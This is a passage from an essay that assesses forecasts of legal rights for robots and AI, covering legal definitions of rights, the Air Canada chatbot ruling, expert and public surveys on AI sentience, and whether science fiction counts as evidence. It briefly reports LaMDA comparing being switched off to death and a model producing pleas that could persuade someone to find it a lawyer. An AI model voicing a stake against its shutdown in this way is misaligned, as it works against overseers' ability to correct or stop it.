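By this measure, AI rights had reached about the fourth stage in 2026. Philosophers had provided the justifications, the heads of AI companies were arguing over whether to take them seriously, and Samadi had founded a group. No machine had routine access to a lawyer. But Milner built his model from movements that had achieved at least some of what they wanted. A movement that formed a few groups and then faded would have passed through the same early stages, so reaching the fourth stage is weak evidence that AI rights will reach the last.

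The planners also listed rights that robots might demand, including an income, time off, a jury of computers and protection against searches of their memory. Nobody seems to have campaigned for chatbots to get time off, but the planners also asked whether cutting off a robot's power might count as cruel and unusual punishment. That was a good guess about what would move people, since Lemoine was impressed when LaMDA compared being switched off to death.

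### No machine can yet sue

A definition of a legal right makes it easier to judge whether a robot has been granted one. McNally and Inayatullah took theirs from Christopher Stone, who set three conditions. The holder must be able to start legal action, in person or through a guardian. The court must take injury to the holder into account. Any remedy must benefit the holder. In Stone's example, a slave is beaten, and the owner sues and keeps the damages. The slave has no right, even though the law has punished the beating.

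Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia, which Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* says was "widely derided as a publicity stunt", showed no sign of meeting any of these conditions. A Virginia law from the same year gave delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", but its effect is to let companies send their machines along the pavement. If a careless driver crushes a robot, the company that owns it sues for the damage and keeps the money, so the robot is in the same position as Stone's slave.

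The Whanganui River in New Zealand meets the conditions, because Parliament made it a legal person in 2017, with guardians who act in its name. McNally and Inayatullah argued that people would first learn to respect the rights of natural things, and could then begin to understand rights for human creations such as robots. The first step has happened in a few places. In some American states, though, it seems to have made the second less likely, because legislators ruled out personhood for AI and for "environmental elements" in the same laws.

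The planners thought robots would gain rights only if this strengthened the capitalist system. Nothing has tested that view yet. Delaware is exploring companies without human members, and if an AI came to own property through one, that would be a good test case.

They also correctly predicted one way companies would use the idea of independent machines. They imagined a manufacturer arguing that it was not liable because its robot had reprogrammed itself. In a case that ended in February 2024, a chatbot on Air Canada's website had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. To avoid paying, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which was an argument for something like machine personhood. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and made the airline pay.

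Several of the planners' other forecasts failed. They expected computers made of living material in the early 1990s and thought a special court for scientific questions might emerge within ten years. But they also wrote that they would not be surprised by right-to-life groups for robots in the 21st century, and Samadi's group comes close to that.

Kurzweil's record is similarly uneven. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 article on his book, lists some of his technical predictions. He expected that within ten years a telephone would translate a caller's words in the caller's own voice, but this took well over twenty. He thought most people would have neural implants in the 2020s, but such implants are still rare. He also expected that scanning an entire human brain would become possible between 2020 and 2025. By 2025 neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of a fruit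 fly's brain, but not a human's.

Both he and the planners may therefore have understood how people would react to machines better than how quickly engineers would build them. Based on these cases alone, that reading would be generous, because their social predictions were also vaguer and so easier to fulfil.

### From insects to chatbots

Winfield's main reason for dismissing robot rights was the distance between the insect-level robots of 2007 and human-level intelligence.

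Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, had already made this kind of comparison, likening the best computer-controlled robots of the time to "the simpler invertebrates". He expected computing power to grow a thousandfold during the 1990s, which should make reptile-like senses and movement possible. That growth would require power to double every year. Doubling every eighteen months would give only a hundredfold rise in ten years. Fourteen years after Moravec's article, Winfield still compared robots to insects, so he had good reason to distrust his colleagues' optimism.

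Winfield's other technical argument, that researchers were decades from understanding how intelligence is organised, has held up less well. He may still be right that nobody understands how intelligence works, but he wrongly assumed that engineers would need that understanding to make progress. They have since built language models without it, by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the networks improved as engineers added more text and computing power.

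He also described the kind of robot that might deserve a hearing: one that would discuss art, philosophy and mathematics, empathise, express opinions, and have hopes or dreams. He mentioned Data and the hero of "The Bicentennial Man". A chatbot in late 2026 has no body, but it can discuss all three subjects at length, write a sympathetic reply to someone in distress and argue for an opinion. Observers still cannot tell whether it hopes for anything.

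In their article, the planners McNally and Inayatullah quoted a complaint from 1983 that no program could tell a dish from a cup, which a phone can now do from a photograph. They also quoted seven abilities that Randall Davis of MIT expected of an expert, and thought computers had the first three: solving problems, explaining results and learning from experience. Current systems have at least some of the others, such as judging what is relevant to a question. They are weakest at the last, which is to perform gradually worse as they approach the limits of their knowledge. For example, a chatbot can describe an invented court case as confidently as a real one.

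Physical robots have progressed much less evenly. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and humanoid robots can run and dance. But nobody sells a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen, clear the table, wash up and put everything away as reliably as a person. Some insects are still impressive by comparison. A bee, with about a million neurons, can find flowers in a strange meadow, land on them in a breeze and fly home.

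This shows a weakness in the phrase "insect-level intelligence", which implies that machines must match one animal after another before they can hold a human conversation. AI systems learned to hold a conversation without first learning to do what a bee does. Winfield's reason still has some force if his forecast is about machines with bodies, but it has lost nearly all its force for chatbots, which are what most people who now argue about machine rights have in mind.

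His conclusion has held up better than his reason for it, partly because he had a second argument. He pointed out that states still did not respect the rights of man everywhere, more than two hundred years after people had set them out. He saw no reason why robots should have an easier time, even if they could plead eloquently for themselves. This argument is about what states will grant, so progress in AI does not weaken it, and the American laws against AI personhood support it.

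However capable machines become and however many people campaign for them, the chance of robot rights can't exceed the chance that a state will agree to grant them. The 4% chance came from multiplying three invented figures: 50% for capability, 80% for calls for rights and 10% for a grant. Raising the first to 90% and the second to 100% increases the combined chance to only 9%.

In 2007, Winfield and Noel Sharkey warned about machines that act on their own without being conscious. These warnings have proved more accurate than their remarks about machine minds, and driverless taxis and automated loan decisions have since confirmed them.

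### Claims that no year can test

Bennett and Daly (2020), in *Recognising rights for robots*, ask separately whether robots could, will and should be granted rights. For the first question, they look at people whom the common law once refused to treat as full persons, and at non-human entities that it treats as persons. Later events can disprove a forecast about whether robots will be granted rights, but not a view about whether they should be.

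On the third question, *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that robots are the wrong kind of thing to have rights. If so, that was true in 1988 and will still be true in 2057, and a law that gave them rights would be a mistake. A philosopher who thinks some chatbots already deserve protection could likewise accept every score for capability, demand and grant without changing her mind. Better science might one day show which machines feel anything, but people would still have to decide what they owed to those machines.

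Birhane and her colleagues make one claim that can be checked against events. They warn that fantasies about robots, once they influence the law, could protect today's AI industry from legal accountability. Air Canada's argument was of this kind, but it failed, and California has since barred a similar defence. Courts and legislators seem to have resisted such arguments so far, and warnings like this one may be part of the reason.

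### What people expect now

Two surveys measured current expectations more systematically, though both asked more about sentience than about law. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports on surveys of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five thought that some AI system was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The question about rights assumed sentience, so the 38% did not necessarily want rights for the chatbots they knew. In the same year, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. A person could consistently support both a ban and some protection for sentient AI in case the ban failed.

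The median forecast in 2023 was that sentient AI would arrive by 2028. That is the nearest deadline of any of these predictions, but there is no agreed test for judging whether it comes true.

Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put a similar question to specialists in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. These were the median answers:

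| Date | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The researchers know far more than the public about how AI systems work but aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, which may be why the two groups' answers are so close. More people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it. Support was still far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and the protections animals now have are modest and took a long time to gain.

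Forecasts of actual rights tend to be vaguer. Dubai Future Foundation's *10 Rights for Bots* (2023) describes a future in which machines with near-human intelligence are common in homes. People may then feel uncomfortable about throwing away obsolete ones, "leading to widespread calls for 'robot rights'". This closely resembles the British paper's forecast, except that people call for rights because they are attached to the machines. *10 Rights for Bots* also reports that sales of consumer service robots rose by 16% in 2020, to $4.4 billion. Those robots cleaned floors and mowed lawns, and people already throw them away with little public protest.

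James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, wrote a book in 2024 about AI and personhood. According to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*, he thinks it possible that AI will eventually have legal rights. He recalls that people once denied personhood to others because of their sex or race, and that they still fight over when human life begins and ends. The second comparison suggests that people could argue over AI for generations without settling the matter. Boyle's forecast is so hedged that it is hard to distinguish from Winfield's. In 2007, Winfield asked himself whether robots would ever have rights and answered "Well, perhaps."

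## Whether a fictional origin discredits a prediction

Many people dismiss forecasts of robot rights without looking at their dates or conditions, because the idea comes from science fiction. The 156 experts who wrote to the European Commission in 2018 partly blamed fiction for the proposal of electronic personality, and Noel Sharkey called machine consciousness a fairytale. Some of this distrust is reasonable, since writers choose events that make good stories. That gives people a reason to check why they believe a forecast, but not to conclude that it is false.

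### What a storyteller has to leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, found that more than half the time people responded to the subject by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argued that they were reasoning from events that never happened. In his view, people treated the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as though it had happened on another planet and might happen here next. They did not exactly believe the films, since nobody who had seen them hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date given for the war.

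Novelists have to choose one outcome, so they can't divide belief among several as forecasters do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Novelists also can't write "I don't know", so they fill every gap with a detail, and readers remember the details as a package. In stories about robot rights, the package is usually a single robot with a humanlike body that speaks well and wants to be free. A chatbot that runs as thousands of copies on rented computers has few of these traits.

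Yudkowsky also expressed the problem in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds on a claim. If a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, 98 bits of evidence raise the odds to 1 to 4, and another five raise them to 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and a film lets its audience skip that step. This is a good objection to forecasting a whole plot, but it is weaker against the bare claim that some state will give some machine a legal right, because that claim contains far fewer details.

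Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to human survival, *Existential Risks*, had described a related "good-story bias". If people's sense of what is realistic comes from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of events that make a good story. Films often show heroes defeating a robot army but hardly ever show humanity suddenly dying out, though sudden extinction may be much more probable. Bostrom suggested that people who suspect this bias in themselves should give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. He presented the influence of films and novels as a supposition, and admitted that the evidence on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous.

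An android pleading for its freedom in court makes a better story than an insurer paying a pedestrian whom a delivery robot has knocked over, so Bostrom's advice favours the insurer as a prediction. A machine that suffers in a warehouse and can't tell anyone would also make a poor film. Correcting for the bias should therefore make people less confident that robots will win famous court cases, and somewhat more worried that a machine could deserve protection without anybody noticing. Bostrom expected the correction to have a similar effect on predictions of disaster, where it would shift probability between disasters and might even raise the total.

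Luciano Floridi was making a different complaint when he called for "less science fiction and more philosophy" in *Robots, Jobs, Taxes, and Responsibilities* (2017). He was criticising electronic personality as a way to settle liability. Roman law made a slave's owner responsible for damage the slave caused, and Floridi thought a similar rule could work for very capable robots. Giving the robots legal personality, he argued, would let the people who should control them escape responsibility. He found it fun to ask whether robots should be "liberated", but also "distracting and irresponsible" when there were more urgent problems. His later paper *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* makes almost the same charge against stories of machines that outgrow human intelligence.

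None of this shows how likely robots are to gain rights. A question that isn't worth a parliament's time now can still become a real one later. Floridi also used the droids in *Star Wars* to explain the Roman rule, so he evidently had no objection to using fiction to clarify a legal idea.

### Does it matter where an idea came from?

Defenders of a forecast can reply that judging a claim by its source is the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, defines it as arguing for a conclusion solely from a claim's origin. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and tobacco companies later used this to argue against similar bans elsewhere. Their argument was bad because the evidence that smoking causes cancer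 doesn't depend on who first acted on it.

Boudry thinks people use this reply too freely. The origin of a belief stops mattering only when the belief has independent support. If someone can prove that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether they learned it while drunk. A person who believes in ghosts because a glass moved across a Ouija board has no such proof, and should lose confidence on learning that people push the glass with tiny movements they don't notice. Boudry uses the philosopher Guy Kahane's term "off-track" for a process that produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true.

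Yudkowsky took much the same position in another essay, *The Genetic Fallacy*. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Without such evidence, Yudkowsky wrote, people need to consider the source of an idea.

Stories are clearly not evidence for two of the claims about robot rights, capability and grant. A scriptwriter needs a robot that can argue and a judge who will listen, regardless of what engineers and parliaments later do. Anyone who expects robots to gain rights only because Data won his hearing has no good reason to expect it. But there is now evidence from outside fiction on both claims. Working chatbots bear on capability, and the American laws against AI personhood count against an early grant of rights.

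Demand for robot rights is a special case because stories can help cause it. A viewer who felt sorry for David in *A.I.* might later sign a petition, though the experiments on fiction have not tested this. A language model trained on stories about pleading machines may also produce pleas, as LaMDA did, and these may persuade someone to find it a lawyer. The popularity of these stories is therefore a modest reason to expect calls for robot rights, even though the writers knew nothing about the future.

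### Testing a principle with an invented machine

Philosophers often reason from cases that they do not expect to happen. In one famous example, a person is connected to a comatose violinist for nine months without consent. De Smedt and De Cruz explain in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (2015) that such stories test general principles. Data's hearing can test the principle that owners may do whatever they like with their machines. A viewer who thinks Maddox would wrong Data by dismantling him has to abandon or restrict that principle, even though Data never existed.

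The result concerns only what a machine like Data would deserve. It isn't evidence about whether anyone will build such a machine or what a court would decide.

De Smedt and De Cruz think fiction can convey consequences more fully than a philosopher's short example, because readers care about the characters. They discuss an episode of *Battlestar Galactica* in which the leaders of a fleet decide to destroy a ship that may have 1,345 people on board to save 47,973 others. The president keeps a note of the ship's name on her desk afterwards. Someone solving a similar problem about a runaway trolley in a philosophy class is unlikely to feel anything comparable.

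*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* argues the opposite. A good thought experiment leaves out anything that could sway the answer for the wrong reason, and fiction adds such details. Some of the evidence that De Smedt and De Cruz report supports this objection. In one experiment, readers picked up an invented "fact" from a story and then claimed they had already known it. Even with examples as short as trolley problems, philosophers' answers depended on the order in which they read them.

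The objection is serious for robots, because an actor's face and voice are often what move an audience most, and a manufacturer can give a machine both. One remedy is to change those details and judge the case again. If Data were a grey cabinet that printed the same answers on paper, a viewer who had sided with him might hand him over to Maddox, which would show that the viewer had been responding to the actor.

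Some critics hold that literature can supply hypotheses but never knowledge. *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* argues in reply that hypotheses are valuable in themselves. Both sides seem right about *R.U.R.* Čapek had no evidence that a manufacturer would ever be able to make products that feel pain. But he used Dr Gall's pain nerves to ask whether one should, a hundred years before AI companies began to discuss the welfare of their models.

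### What a story should do to a reader's estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how little a story should change a forecast. A reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that some state will give a robot a legal right of its own by 2060. The reader then learns that a novelist has published a story in which a robot wins its freedom.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule for changing one's mind is

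new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Writers have been producing such stories for a century without knowing what any future parliament will do. If the chance of this one appearing was 95% whether or not robots will gain the right, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9, so a reader who started at 10% should still say 10%. A hundred more stories of the same kind would make no difference, because each would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

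Yudkowsky gives an author's choice some weight only if it reflects the author's real forecast. Suppose the novelist also advises a parliament on robot law, and had a 60% chance of writing the story if the right was coming and a 50% chance if it wasn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, which raises the reader's estimate from 10% to about 12%.

Now suppose that the reader, starting again from 10%, sees a short government paper on robot rights instead and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The estimate rises to about 14%. Over the next week ten newspapers report on the paper. If the reader treats each article as a new piece of evidence with the same ratio, there are eleven pieces in all, counting the paper, and the odds become

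(1/9) × 1.5¹¹ ≈ 9.6,

which is a probability of about 91%. But the journalists wrote their articles because they had seen the paper, and they would have done so whether or not robots were going to gain rights. Once the reader knows about the paper, each article has a ratio of 1, and the estimate should stay at 14%. If one journalist also interviewed a judge, the interview would count separately.

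Much of the coverage in December 2006 was like this. Even the British paper probably drew on earlier forecasts, since it seems to have borrowed from the Hawaii planners, who had drawn on Lehman-Wilzig. Counting the works of 1981, 1988 and 2006 as three separate opinions would be a smaller version of the same mistake.

### Forecasts that nobody prints

Counting published forecasts is also misleading because some opinions are more likely to be published than others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons for this, though it concerns forecasts of human-level AI, not robot rights. People tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google results than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people think. People who expect a change soon are more worried about it and so talk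 about it more. People who are optimistic about a field are also more likely to join it and become its experts.

Records of forecasts can add their own bias. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. One collection of AI predictions listed Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's, although Kapor had committed himself to the same date. Some omissions are harder to correct, because if ten people write books about 2050, those who expect human-level AI by then will mention it, while the others will probably write about something else.

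An invented example shows how large the effect could be. In it, ten of 200 roboticists expect robots to have legal rights by 2060. Newspapers quote eight of the ten, because their view is surprising, and four of the other 190. Even if every quotation is accurate, two thirds of the roboticists readers see quoted hold this view, although only 5% of all 200 do.

The real effect on forecasts of human-level AI seems to be much smaller. In a comparison it calls "rough and non-rigorous", AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for robot rights.

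Selection can favour sceptics too. British roboticists had little reason to say publicly that robots would not soon have rights until the government paper raised the possibility. The Times then quoted three who dismissed the idea, but they were no more representative of their profession than the enthusiasts were. A survey is a better guide because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, so those with unremarkable opinions answer as well. Dreksler and colleagues' survey of AI researchers is therefore more informative than a collection of quotations, although it was about subjective experience, not law.

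### "It's only science fiction"

If writers would have produced stories about robot rights whether or not the forecast was correct, the stories have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are evidence neither for nor against it. Writers described journeys to the moon and journeys back in time long before anyone could make either, and only the moon journeys have happened. Calling both ideas science fiction would not have helped anyone predict which one would happen.

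This is compatible with Bostrom's advice to lower one's confidence in dramatic scenarios, because he was correcting an estimate that films had already inflated. Suppose the reader who started at 10% realises that four of those percentage points came only from having seen so many robots on screen. She should lower her estimate to 6% once, then consider the other evidence. Someone who reached 10% by studying how courts came to treat companies as persons would not need to lower her estimate for this reason.

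Fiction can also lead people to underestimate how likely a prediction is. Officials in Hawaii ridiculed the planners who wrote about robot rights, and Pountain found the British paper funnier than anything on television. A reader who rejects the idea because it sounds like a film is still basing the judgment on films. Yudkowsky warns against this with the phrase "reversed stupidity is not intelligence," meaning that an idea's appearance in an unreliable source is not evidence that it is false.

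### Four checks for any prediction

Harris quotes two early predictions that are useful test cases. In 1960 the philosopher Sidney Hook wrote that a situation like the one in *R.U.R.* "may someday come to pass". In 2009 Singer and Sagan wrote that if people develop super-intelligent machines, which they thought likely, "their rights will need protection, too".

A reader can first check whether a prediction depends on a condition. Singer and Sagan's prediction applies only if people build super-intelligent machines, so a reader who thinks this will never happen can still accept it. Hook gives no condition. If the prediction comes from a news story, the reader should find the original, because the headline may have left out an "if".

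The next thing to check is whether the prediction has to come true within a set period. Neither example has one. A prediction that something will happen "someday" can never be proved wrong, so its author deserves less credit if it eventually comes true.

Independent support for a prediction is the evidence that remains after excluding stories and documents that only repeat other documents. Hook's remark has none, because it rests on the play. Singer and Sagan had evidence in the long human record of ignoring the suffering of animals. That record supports their fear that people would fail to recognise a machine's feelings, but not their view that super-intelligent machines are likely.

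Finally, it matters whether the prediction is about what robots will be able to do, whether people will demand rights for them, whether states will grant those rights, or whether robots will deserve them. Hook's prediction could be about almost anything in *R.U.R.*, where people demand rights for robots, robots kill people and no state grants anything. Singer and Sagan's is mainly about what robots would deserve, since they assume that such machines would have moral rights and say that these would need protecting. A newspaper could have reported their sentence under the headline "Robots will get rights", but they had not predicted that any state would grant those rights.
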